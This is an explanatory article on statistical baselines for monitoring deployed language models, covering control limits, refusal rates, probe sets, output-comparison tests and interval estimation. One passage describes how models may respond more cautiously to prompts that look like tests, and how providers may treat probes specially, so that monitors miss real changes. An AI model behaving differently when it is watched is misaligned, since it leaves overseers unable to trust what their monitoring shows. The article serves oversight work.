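# Estimating a baseline for monitoring the behaviour of deployed language models

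## Why monitoring a deployed model needs a baseline

Monitoring a deployed language model means measuring its behaviour at regular intervals and comparing each measurement with earlier ones. The quantity measured is a behavioural indicator, a number computed from the model's outputs that tracks one behaviour, such as the share of conversations in which the model refuses a request. A reading is the indicator's value for one period, usually a day. Earlier readings supply the baseline. Most of the statistical methods come from industrial process control, which engineers developed in the 1920s and 1930s to separate real faults in a production line from ordinary variation in its output.

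### What can change behind an unchanged name

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which are set during training. A production language model is one that a provider runs on servers as a service, and users or other companies' software send it requests under a fixed name. Besides the weights, its answers depend on the provider's system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), filters that block certain requests or answers, search and other tools, and software that routes each request to one model or another.

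All of these parts can change while the name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes by layer. Changes to the model include new weights and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to reduce computing costs. Changes to the surrounding system can affect system prompts, filters, retrieval, tool access, routing and the amount of computation allowed per answer. The name deepseek-chat, under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek sells access to its models, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases, which DeepSeek documented publicly. None of the nine providers examined in the paper gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation.

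Some providers offer dated model names, each meant to denote one frozen version, but even these may not guarantee constant behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, sent identical prompts to one dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 calls each time. In each call, the model decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. Taken together, the nine measured effects of gender, origin and university differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). However, no single effect passed the stricter of Facchini's tests, and the outputs alone cannot show what, if anything, the provider changed.

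Finally, the live traffic, meaning the requests that real users send, changes when new customers arrive, a school term begins, or somebody publishes a way around the filters. The indicator may then move even though the provider has changed nothing.

### A refusal rate of 5.5%

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant. Every day the company samples 1,000 random conversations from live traffic, and a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each one as a refusal or not. Today the grader finds 55 refusals, or 5.5%.

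The company cannot conclude anything from this figure without knowing the usual refusal rate. Today was an ordinary day if the assistant normally refuses in 5.4% of conversations, but today's rate was more than a third higher than usual if it normally refuses in 4%. Even if the company knows that the usual rate is 4%, it cannot tell whether anything has happened until it also knows how much the daily rate varies on ordinary days.

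Random sampling alone makes the measured refusal rate vary from day to day. If the true rate is 4% and the company grades 1,000 independent conversations a day, the standard deviation of the daily reading (roughly, its typical distance from the mean) is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points. Today's reading of 5.5% is 2.4 standard deviations above the usual level, and chance alone produces a reading at least that high about once in eighty days. If the company had graded 10,000 conversations a day, the standard deviation would be 0.20 points, 5.5% would be more than seven standard deviations above the usual level, and chance would no longer be a credible explanation. Anything else that varies from day to day adds to the sampling variation, so with 1,000 conversations the company should expect a standard deviation of at least 0.62 points.

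The same reasoning applies to research on changes in model behaviour. Facchini repeated the GPT-4.1 test five weeks after the second run to get a baseline for the change over the year. The advantage of founders from elite universities had shrunk by 0.10 standard deviations in the year and moved by about 0.01 in the five weeks. The advantage of female founders moved as much in five weeks as it had in twelve months, so its change over the year could be ordinary variation. One repeat gives only a rough baseline, but many studies have less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews five earlier studies of behavioural change and notes that none states how small a change it could have detected. Providers face the same problem. When users complained about Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in March 2026, the company at first found the complaints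 hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Two things called a "baseline interval"

People who work on monitoring use "baseline interval" in two senses. It can mean a stretch of time, measured in days or readings, as in "the baseline interval was the month of March". It can also mean a range of values, whose width is measured in percentage points, as in "today's rate lies outside the baseline interval".

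The observation period and the range of values treated as ordinary need separate names, because "the team extended the baseline interval" could refer to either. Observing for more days usually makes the estimate of ordinary behaviour more precise, whereas widening the range means that fewer readings raise an alarm and more real changes are missed.

The **baseline window** is the period, or the set of readings, from which a team estimates ordinary behaviour. The **baseline interval** is the range within which readings should fall while nothing has changed. In the example, the window is the thirty days before today, with a mean reading of 4.0% and a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points. The company computes the interval from those thirty readings, and the interval's width depends on how often the company will accept an ordinary reading falling outside it.

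### Phases, control limits and false alarms

Process control has two phases. In Phase I, according to *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024), practitioners collect readings in time order and study them in retrospect to define a baseline of normal operating conditions. In Phase II, they compare each new reading with that baseline as it comes in.

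Phase I includes checking the readings as well as computing their mean. If one of the company's thirty readings were 9% because a faulty filter had blocked harmless requests for half a day, the company would need to find the fault and remove the reading in Phase I. Removing a high reading with no known cause could bias the estimates, because the reading may be valid. Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that most learning about a process happens in Phase I, and they criticise researchers for moving on to Phase II too quickly.

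Control limits are the values beyond which a reading raises an alarm. By convention they lie three standard deviations either side of the baseline mean, which puts the company's limits at 2.14% and 5.86%. Today's 5.5% falls between them, so it raises no alarm. *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the probability underlying such limits "a purely arbitrary number" and says the choice depends on the amount of risk that management will accept.

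The false alarm rate is the probability that one reading raises an alarm when nothing has changed. If the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve), and the true mean and standard deviation are known, three-standard-deviation limits give a false alarm rate of 0.27%. The average run length is the mean number of readings until an alarm. When nothing has changed, it equals one divided by the false alarm rate. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control, gives it as 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings, for this case. With one reading a day, that is about one false alarm a year. A company that tracks twenty indicators this way should expect one every eighteen or nineteen days.

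Both figures depend on the conditions attached to them. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the only guarantee is that no more than about 11% of the readings from a stable process fall outside the limits. For a count that averages 0.8 events per period, which could be a rare behaviour such as misuse of a tool, NIST finds a 0.9% chance of exceeding the upper limit, where a normal distribution would give about 0.1%. The refusal example is affected much less, because at forty refusals a day the distribution is close to normal. Its exact false alarm rate is 0.30%, and its average run length is about 330 days.

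After a real change, the average run length should be short. The following figures for the company's assistant show how it depends on the size of the change, assuming 1,000 independent conversations a day and limits fixed at 2.14% and 5.86%.

| True refusal rate | Chance that a day's reading raises an alarm | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% (no change) | 0.30% | about 330 days |
| 4.5% | 2.3% | 43 days |
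| 5.0% | 11% | 9 days |
| 5.5% | 31% | 3 days |

If the true rate had risen to 5.5% this morning, the company would still have had about a 70% chance of seeing no alarm today. A rise to 4.5% would take six weeks to detect on average. Narrower limits would shorten these delays but produce more false alarms. Research papers usually set limits that give an average of 200 or 370 readings before a false alarm, but Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing this number based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in each case. Readings inside the limits do not prove that the rate is stable. NIST gives an example of thirty points within the limits, where the first 25 are above the centre line and the last five are below it. This pattern needs an explanation even though no point crosses a limit.

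### The monitoring problem in general form

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, carries this scheme over to deployed models. Each completed interaction t, consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback, yields a score Zₜ. For refusals the score can be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not, and the company's daily reading is then the mean of 1,000 such scores. In the simplest version the scores follow a reference distribution F₀ up to an unknown moment κ and another distribution F₁ after it. A monitoring procedure computes a statistic Wₜ from the scores so far and raises an alarm when that statistic first exceeds a threshold b:

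τ = the first t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

The threshold b limits false alarms while F₀ still holds. Within that limit, the alarm time τ should come as soon as possible after κ. The company's control limits are a special case that uses daily readings instead of single scores. Here W is the number of standard deviations between today's reading and 4%, and b is 3. Other choices of W accumulate evidence over many readings and detect small shifts sooner. Statisticians call the general problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it at a much smaller scale, within a single answer, where the change is the point at which the model starts to make things up.

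F₀ is the mathematical form of the baseline. The theory assumes F₀ is known, but a monitoring team has to estimate it from a baseline window. Xie's paper is a short commentary without experiments, and much of its value is in explaining why the simple version of the theory fits language models badly. Three of the theory's assumptions are doubtful for these models.

The first is independence. Users often rephrase a refused request and try again, and one business customer may send hundreds of near-identical requests in an afternoon. Refusals then arrive in clusters. Xie therefore treats interactions as a dependent process, in which earlier exchanges shape later prompts, and suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given its past values. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that positive correlation between successive readings can lead to many misleading signals unless the analyst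 modifies the standard methods.

A baseline also depends on stable inputs. Suppose a company's assistant refuses 3% of general requests and 13% of medical ones, and medical requests make up a tenth of live traffic. The overall refusal rate is 4%. If the medical share rises to a quarter, the overall rate becomes 5.5%, even though the model treats each kind of request exactly as before. An alarm would be statistically correct, because the distribution of scores has changed, but an engineer who looked for a fault in the model would find none.

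The third is that one fixed process generates the readings. Factory staff usually know when a machine has been replaced, but a company that buys access to a model may not learn of a new filter or version. If such a change falls within the baseline window, the estimated F₀ blends two processes and describes neither. Behaviour may also keep shifting after the change, so there is no single F₁ to detect. The average run length is also less suitable here, because it is most useful where an alarm stops the process. An assistant with live users normally keeps running while engineers investigate, so new readings keep arriving before anyone knows whether the process has changed.

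## Behavioural indicators and where their readings come from

Every behavioural indicator has four parts: the population of requests it covers, the behaviour it tracks, the grader that labels each output, and the summary that turns a period's labels into one reading. For the company's refusal rate, the population is all the day's conversations with the assistant, and the summary is the share of the 1,000 sampled conversations that the grader labels as refusals.

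Changing any of these parts gives a different number for the same model. Suppose a quarter of the 1,000 conversations are greetings and thanks, which contain nothing to refuse. If the company leaves them out, the refusal rate is 40 out of 750, or 5.3%, instead of 4%. If it counts the assistant's replies instead of whole conversations, with an average of five replies per conversation, the rate is 40 out of 5,000, or 0.8%. All three figures are correct, but a team that compares one of them with a baseline built from another will see a shift even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

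The definition of a behaviour can determine whether an indicator rises or falls. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. One of their indicators was the share of 50 programming problems for which the model's unedited output ran and passed the tests. For GPT-4 this share fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code that the testing site could not run. When the researchers removed everything but the code, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A company whose software runs the output directly needs the first measure, while a programmer who copies code from a chat window would care more about the second.

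Graders need a rule for outputs that contain conflicting answers. In an experiment in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026), one of Google's Gemini models had to assign a borrower to a risk category using rules in the prompt. With one wording of the question, the model sometimes began with "High risk", worked through the rules and then changed its answer to "Medium risk", the correct category. A grader that reads only the opening marks these answers as errors, while one that reads to the end marks every answer to that wording as correct.

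### Proportions, counts, scores and distributions

The refusal rate is a proportion. Proportions suit behaviours that a grader can label yes or no and that occur often enough to appear in a day's sample. They are also convenient because their sampling variation depends only on the rate and the number of conversations, which is how we got the 0.62 percentage points for a 4% rate. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. It answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June.

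Rare events are better monitored by counting them across all conversations than by grading a small sample. Suppose the assistant can use tools, meaning software that sends emails or edits files on the user's behalf, and that it makes an unauthorised tool call in one conversation out of 5,000. A daily sample of 1,000 conversations then contains 0.2 such calls on average, and on 82% of days it contains none. If the true rate doubled, the sample would still contain none on 67% of days. Checking every conversation is easy in this case, since a program can compare each logged tool call with a list of permissions. With 50,000 conversations a day, the company would expect ten unauthorised calls, with a standard deviation of about three (for independent rare events, the square root of the mean). A doubling to twenty would then be noticeable within a day or so. If events are too rare even for daily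 counts, the company can record the number of conversations between one event and the next.

Some behaviours vary by degree, such as the length of an answer or how flattering it is, which a grader might score from one to five. The usual summary is the mean, whose standard deviation is that of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number. If the lengths of single answers have a standard deviation of 150 words, the daily mean of 1,000 answers has a standard deviation of 4.7 words. The team has to estimate the standard deviation from the data, because it can't be calculated from the mean alone, as it can from a proportion. Scores can also show changes that a proportion misses. On the sensitive questions, GPT-4's average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the June version refused with a one-line apology where the March version had explained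 its reasons.

The fourth kind of indicator keeps the whole distribution of responses. Suppose the company's grader sorts conversations into full answers, partial answers and refusals, and the baseline shares are 90%, 6% and 4%. On a later day they are 84%, 12% and 4%. The refusal rate has not moved, yet the assistant gives partial answers twice as often. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure such changes with two distances. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

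D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.06 + 0.06 + 0) = 0.06

In other words, 6% of conversations would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with m, the average of the two:

D_JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0.008 in this case. Both measures are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to changes in rare categories, so a move from 0% to 1% counts more than a move from 50% to 51%.

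To build a baseline, Garcia-Lorite and Merino send a model the same prompt many times, in a fresh session each time, and sort the answers into categories. They asked the Gemini model fifty times for the best music album ever. At the lowest of their three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is), it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of runs and *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the prompt began by saying the user was American, *Abbey Road* led with 64%, a total variation distance of 0.54 from the original answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to tools. Its test compares how often a model picks each available option in a set of prompt templates and adds up the squared differences.

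A distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether behaviour has improved or got worse. It is also usually above zero when nothing has changed, because two random samples rarely match exactly. For example, if three categories have true shares of 90%, 6% and 4% on two ordinary days, samples of 1,000 conversations from each day differ by a total variation of about 0.013 on average. A team that tracks a distance therefore has to learn its ordinary level first, as with any other indicator.

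### Live traffic and probe sets

Readings from live traffic describe the behaviour users encounter, with the deployed system prompt, filters and routing in place. They also cover requests that nobody on the team would have thought of. Garcia-Lorite and Merino value production logs for this reason, and recommend feeding newly observed prompts and failures into later rounds of testing. Where some requests are scarce, they suggest grouping similar ones into classes, which assumes that requests within a class are interchangeable. Sampling live traffic needs no extra calls to the model, but it does require grading the responses and protecting users' privacy. Outside auditors usually have no access to the conversations.

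The mix of requests in live traffic can change, so a larger share of medical requests could raise the company's refusal rate to 5.5% even if the model stayed the same. A probe set rules this out because it is a fixed list of prompts that a team sends repeatedly. If the reading then changes by more than chance would explain, and the grader has stayed the same, the model must have changed. Here, "the model" means everything between the prompt and the answer. Probes sent through the company's own product also detect changes to its system prompt or filters, while probes sent directly to the provider's model bypass both.

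Fixed prompts can also make the readings steadier. For example, an assistant might always refuse 20 of the 1,000 prompts in a probe set, refuse another 40 half the time, and never refuse the rest. The expected rate is again 4%. Only the 40 uncertain prompts contribute to the random variation, so the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 refusals, or 0.32 percentage points, about half the figure for live traffic. A reading of 5.5% would therefore be 4.7 standard deviations above the baseline, compared with 2.4 for the same reading from live traffic.

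This precision applies only to the prompts on the list. A probe set written last year contains none of this year's tricks for getting around the filters, and single prompts provide little evidence about behaviour that emerges late in a long conversation. The refusal rate on the probes estimates the rate that users experience only if the company has chosen or weighted the prompts to match its traffic. Each reading also requires a full round of calls to the model, plus grading.

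### Comparing old outputs with new ones

A team can also use probes without a particular behaviour in mind. It stores a set of outputs, later collects new outputs from the same prompts, and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for services that offer no view of the model itself. In their main experiments they took 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia text for the model to continue, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from a reference model and ten from the model under test. They limited each continuation to 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The similarity k of two continuations of the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy,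 combines three averages:

MMD = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old and a new continuation resemble each other as much as two old ones do, and the statistic is close to zero. To estimate how much it varies by chance, the auditor can pool all the continuations, split them at random into two groups, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. A value that random splits rarely produce indicates a real difference. For a monitoring team, the old continuations are those from the baseline window.

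Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models with known alterations, namely quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only difference was 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. The test also detected further training on a small dataset more than half of the time, even when the dataset was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The researchers then examined 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

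The choice of similarity function determines which differences the test can find. If k is 1 when both outputs are refusals and 0 otherwise, the statistic for each prompt becomes the squared difference between the old and new refusal rates. An indicator on a probe set is therefore a narrow version of the same test. It measures the change the team cares about and misses most other changes in the text.

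In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use simpler indicators. They have the model write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and reduce each text to numbers such as its word count, its share of long words or a sentiment score. For each feature, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the old and new distributions. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have fewer than 200 words, the gap at 200 words is 0.15. With many features, some will differ by chance, so the researchers divide the significance threshold by the number of tests.

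As a check, they split each of five OpenAI models' texts in half and compared the halves using a measure of how predictable the text is. The test correctly found no difference in all five cases, and it easily separated different models. They also mixed the output of two models to imitate a provider that switches models while a team is still collecting texts. With 11,000 texts in each collection, a test using only word count detected a difference of three percentage points in the mixture in 97% of comparisons, but never detected a difference of two points. Detecting such small differences takes far more text than Gao and colleagues' 250 continuations. The OpenAI models were also old completion models, four of which the company has since retired.

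### Prompts on the border between two answers

Repeating any of these tests every hour can become expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions DailyBench, a project that tracked five services with a standard benchmark and stopped after forty days because of the cost. The paper's own method, B3IT, needs only the first token of each answer.

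A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature of zero it should always produce the most probable one, so for most prompts the first token of the output is the same every time, even after a small change to the weights. But for some prompts the top two tokens are almost equally probable, and the output switches between them from call to call. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears. In their analysis, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if there is a tie and falls to zero otherwise. Exact ties should be very rare, but border inputs still occur because computers round the numbers and calculations on busy servers vary slightly from run to run.

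The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts to the model, three times each, at temperature zero. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these border inputs fifty times and record the share of each token.
3. At every later check, send five border inputs three times each, and average the total variation distances from the recorded shares.

Using five prompts guards against bad luck. When two tokens are equally likely, three calls all return the same token a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. This happens with all five prompts about one time in a thousand.

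Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with up to nine billion weights, altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. B3IT scored 0.9 at the equivalent of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that uses only outputs, a version of Gao and colleagues' test at temperature zero, scored 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67. Tracking the model's log probabilities works slightly better than either method, but only some providers disclose them. B3IT detected even a single step of further training with a score of 0.87.

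The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. Border inputs do not carry over from one model to another, so each model needs its own search. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log directly confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

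### When probes get special treatment

A fixed list of prompts is useful only if the service handles them like any other request. Dima and colleagues point out that training data probably include many common benchmarks, so a model may do better on those questions than on similar ones that were not in its training data. A team that uses a public benchmark as its probe set could see steady readings while behaviour on real requests changes. A model might also respond more cautiously to a prompt that looks like a test than to a hurried message from a customer, even if that exact prompt never appeared in its training data.

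The provider's software can also make probe readings differ from those of live requests. Gao and colleagues report that one company they audited disclosed in 2024 that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. With such caching, a probe sent in the same words every morning could return an answer stored before a change. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behaved differently at temperature zero than very low temperatures would suggest, and they suspect that providers handle that setting specially. Their probes use zero, whereas ordinary applications often run at higher temperatures. A team can reduce these risks by basing its probes on real requests, keeping them unpublished, using the product's normal settings, and occasionally checking that probes and live requests of the same kind produce similar readings.

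### Any change, or a change that matters

Two-sample tests and border inputs check whether the outputs have changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT to react to any change, however small, but most small changes will make no difference to users. Gao and colleagues found that their distance between models only moderately predicted the difference in the share of programming problems solved (R² = 0.39, so the distance accounted for 39% of the variation). Some pairs of models were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both failed in different ways.

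One of Dima and colleagues' experiments shows that detecting a change reveals little about its nature. They added a sentence to the system prompt of a Llama model that writes book reviews, telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. The same sentence with "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but the direction of the shift would have misled anyone trying to infer the wording of the second sentence.

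A negative result also doesn't rule out a change in behaviour. If the provider adds a filter that blocks certain medical questions, the first token of the answer to a one-token prompt will probably stay the same, and so will the continuation of a Wikipedia snippet. The company's refusal rate for medical requests could double without either method detecting a change. These detectors work best as an inexpensive way to tell when to look closer, alongside indicators for the behaviours that matter to the company.

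### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known report of a changed model depended on its choice of probes. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

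All 500 numbers in the study were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the same test with 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On their account, neither version worked out the answer. The March version listed the possible divisors but declared the number prime without trying them. The default answer had changed between versions. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour, which cheaper later training regularly alters. By that distinction, the study had shown a change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

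Chen and colleagues' revised study tests GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, but much less than in the original study. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite. The size of the fall therefore depends on the test set. The last two rows of the table are calculations that assume the March answers on the primes were the same in both versions of the study.

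| Numbers in the test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Composites only | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% prime) | about 73% | about 89% |

On numbers drawn at random, then, the June version would have appeared to improve, simply because most numbers are composite.

The critics' claim that all the versions were equally bad is too strong for the revised data. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, but many in the revised study are even or end in five, and the March version could recognise these. Writing out its reasoning also raised that version's score, from 59.6% without the instruction to think step by step to 84.0% with it. The June version did not follow the instruction; its answers averaged four characters, and it scored 51% either way.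 So the behaviour did change in a way that mattered to anyone who relied on that prompt. Accuracy on 500 primes was a poor measure of this change, which the share of "composite" answers and the average answer length would have shown at once.

The company needs both harmful and harmless requests in its probe set, with a separate refusal rate for each group. If the set contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and a general rise in refusals would look like better judgement.

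## Confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals

A baseline interval should contain the readings that occur while nothing has changed. A team can use one baseline window to calculate a confidence interval for the true average, a prediction interval for the next reading, and a tolerance interval for a given share of all future readings. In the example below, the widest is seven times as wide as the narrowest.

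From here on, the company grades 500 conversations a day instead of 1,000, to save money. Its baseline window is 28 days, which includes four of each weekday. The grader labelled 560 of the 14,000 conversations in that window as refusals, so the baseline rate is 4.0%. The calculations assume that each conversation independently has a 4% chance of a refusal. Real readings usually vary more than this (overdispersion), which widens all three intervals.

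### Three intervals from the same 28 days

A **confidence interval** gives the range in which the true refusal rate plausibly lies. The observed rate p̂ is an estimate from N = 14,000 conversations, and its standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 14,000) = 0.00166, or 0.17 percentage points. A normally distributed estimate lands within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is:

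p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / N) = 4.0% ± 0.32 points, or about 3.7% to 4.3%

A **prediction interval** gives the range in which the next reading should fall. That reading can differ from 4.0% for two reasons. The new day's n = 500 conversations are a random sample, with a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 / 500, and the baseline rate is itself an estimate, with a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 / 14,000. The two samples are independent, so the variances add up:

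p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n + 1/N)) = 4.0% ± 1.75 points, or about 2.3% to 5.7%

Nearly all of this width comes from random variation on the new day. The standard deviation in the formula is 0.89 points, and it would still be 0.88 if the company knew the true rate exactly.

A **tolerance interval** contains at least a stated share of all future readings, with a stated confidence. It therefore needs two percentages, for example 95% of readings with 95% confidence. For normally distributed readings the usual formula is x̄ ± ks, where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m = 28 daily readings, and the factor k is approximately:

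k = 1.96 √((m − 1)(1 + 1/m) / χ²)

Here χ² is the 5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For 28 readings it is 16.15, which gives k = 2.58. The factor is larger than 1.96 mainly because the 28 readings may, by chance, have varied less than usual. Dividing 27 by 16.15 allows for a true variance up to 1.7 times the observed one. If s is 0.88 points, as expected from random sampling, the interval runs from 1.7% to 6.3%.

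The last column of the table gives the share of ordinary days that would fall outside each range if the true rate were exactly 4%.

| 95% interval | What it should contain | Range | Ordinary days outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The true refusal rate | 3.7% to 4.3% | 73% |
| Prediction | The next day's reading | 2.3% to 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Tolerance (95% confidence) | At least 95% of future readings | 1.7% to 6.3% | 0.9% |

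### Which interval suits an alarm

If the company uses the confidence interval as its alarm limits, a day with 500 conversations avoids an alarm only if it has 19, 20 or 21 refusals, since only those counts give a rate between 3.7% and 4.3%. Any other count raises an alarm, which happens on 73% of ordinary days, or about five days a week. A longer baseline makes this worse. With 280 days of data, the interval shrinks to between 3.9% and 4.1%, so only a day with exactly 20 refusals falls inside it, and 91% of ordinary days raise an alarm. More data give a more precise estimate of the true average but don't reduce the scatter of daily rates around it. The confidence interval is therefore useful for reporting the average refusal rate but is a poor guide to the rate to expect on a single day.

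The prediction interval is the right choice for a decision about the next reading. A 95% interval still produces a false alarm about every twenty days, so a company that wants fewer can replace 1.96 with 3. This widens the limits to 1.3% and 6.7% and lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.24%. The interval must also be calculated for the number of conversations in the reading. If the company grades only 300 conversations on a Sunday, the 95% range is 1.8% to 6.2%. For the average of a whole week, or 3,500 conversations, it is 3.3% to 4.7%.

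A tolerance interval suits limits that the company sets once and keeps for months. The 95% coverage of a prediction interval is an average over all the baselines the company might have collected. The baseline it did collect may give limits that are slightly too narrow, which would cause extra false alarms for as long as the company used them. A tolerance interval is wider, which makes this less likely.

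### Rates close to zero

The confidence interval above is the Wald interval, the standard textbook one. It works well for 560 refusals in 14,000 conversations but badly for rare behaviours. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, which is the share of samples whose interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval rises to 94.5% at a sample size of 591 and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

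This happens because events come in whole numbers. With 591 conversations, a sample with exactly one event gives an interval that ends at 0.5006%, just above the true rate. With 592, it ends at 0.4997%, just below. About 15% of samples contain exactly one event, and at 592 conversations all their intervals miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 conversations and falls to 85.2% at 954. Brown and colleagues show that coverage in large samples can be as low as 90.5% even when the expected number of events is ten or more, although textbooks often say that the interval is safe if that number is at least five or ten. If a sample contains no events, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the behaviour were impossible.

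The Wilson interval avoids this collapse. The textbook formula takes the standard deviation from the observed rate, which makes it zero when the observed rate is zero. Wilson's method takes it from each candidate rate p in turn, and keeps every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)/n), of p. Solving that condition for p gives:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

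where x is the number of events, n the number of conversations and z = 1.96.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the rate at which x or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would. When x is zero, the upper end is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is about 3.7/n. A team that wants only an upper limit can replace 0.025 with 0.05, which gives about 3/n.

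| Events observed | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 in 14,000 | 3.68% to 4.32% | 3.69% to 4.34% | 3.68% to 4.34% |
| 1 in 500 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.12% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| 0 in 14,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.027% | 0% to 0.026% |

The choice of interval makes almost no difference for the company's refusal rate. But for one event in 500 conversations, the textbook interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is about half that of the other two intervals.

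Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at 95% amounts to adding two events and two non-events to the data and then applying the textbook formula. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", because its coverage is often well above 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how much wider the exact interval is and how much larger a sample it needs to compensate. However, the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, which the Wilson interval does not. When the expected number of events is about 0.18, a single event puts the lower end of the Wilson interval above the true rate, and coverage falls to 83.8%. A team that has to defend a claim about a very rare behaviour may reasonably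 accept the exact interval's extra width.

### A skewed indicator

The number of conversations between one unauthorised tool call and the next is strongly skewed, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. If such calls occur independently and the mean gap is 5,000 conversations, the standard deviation is almost 5,000 as well.

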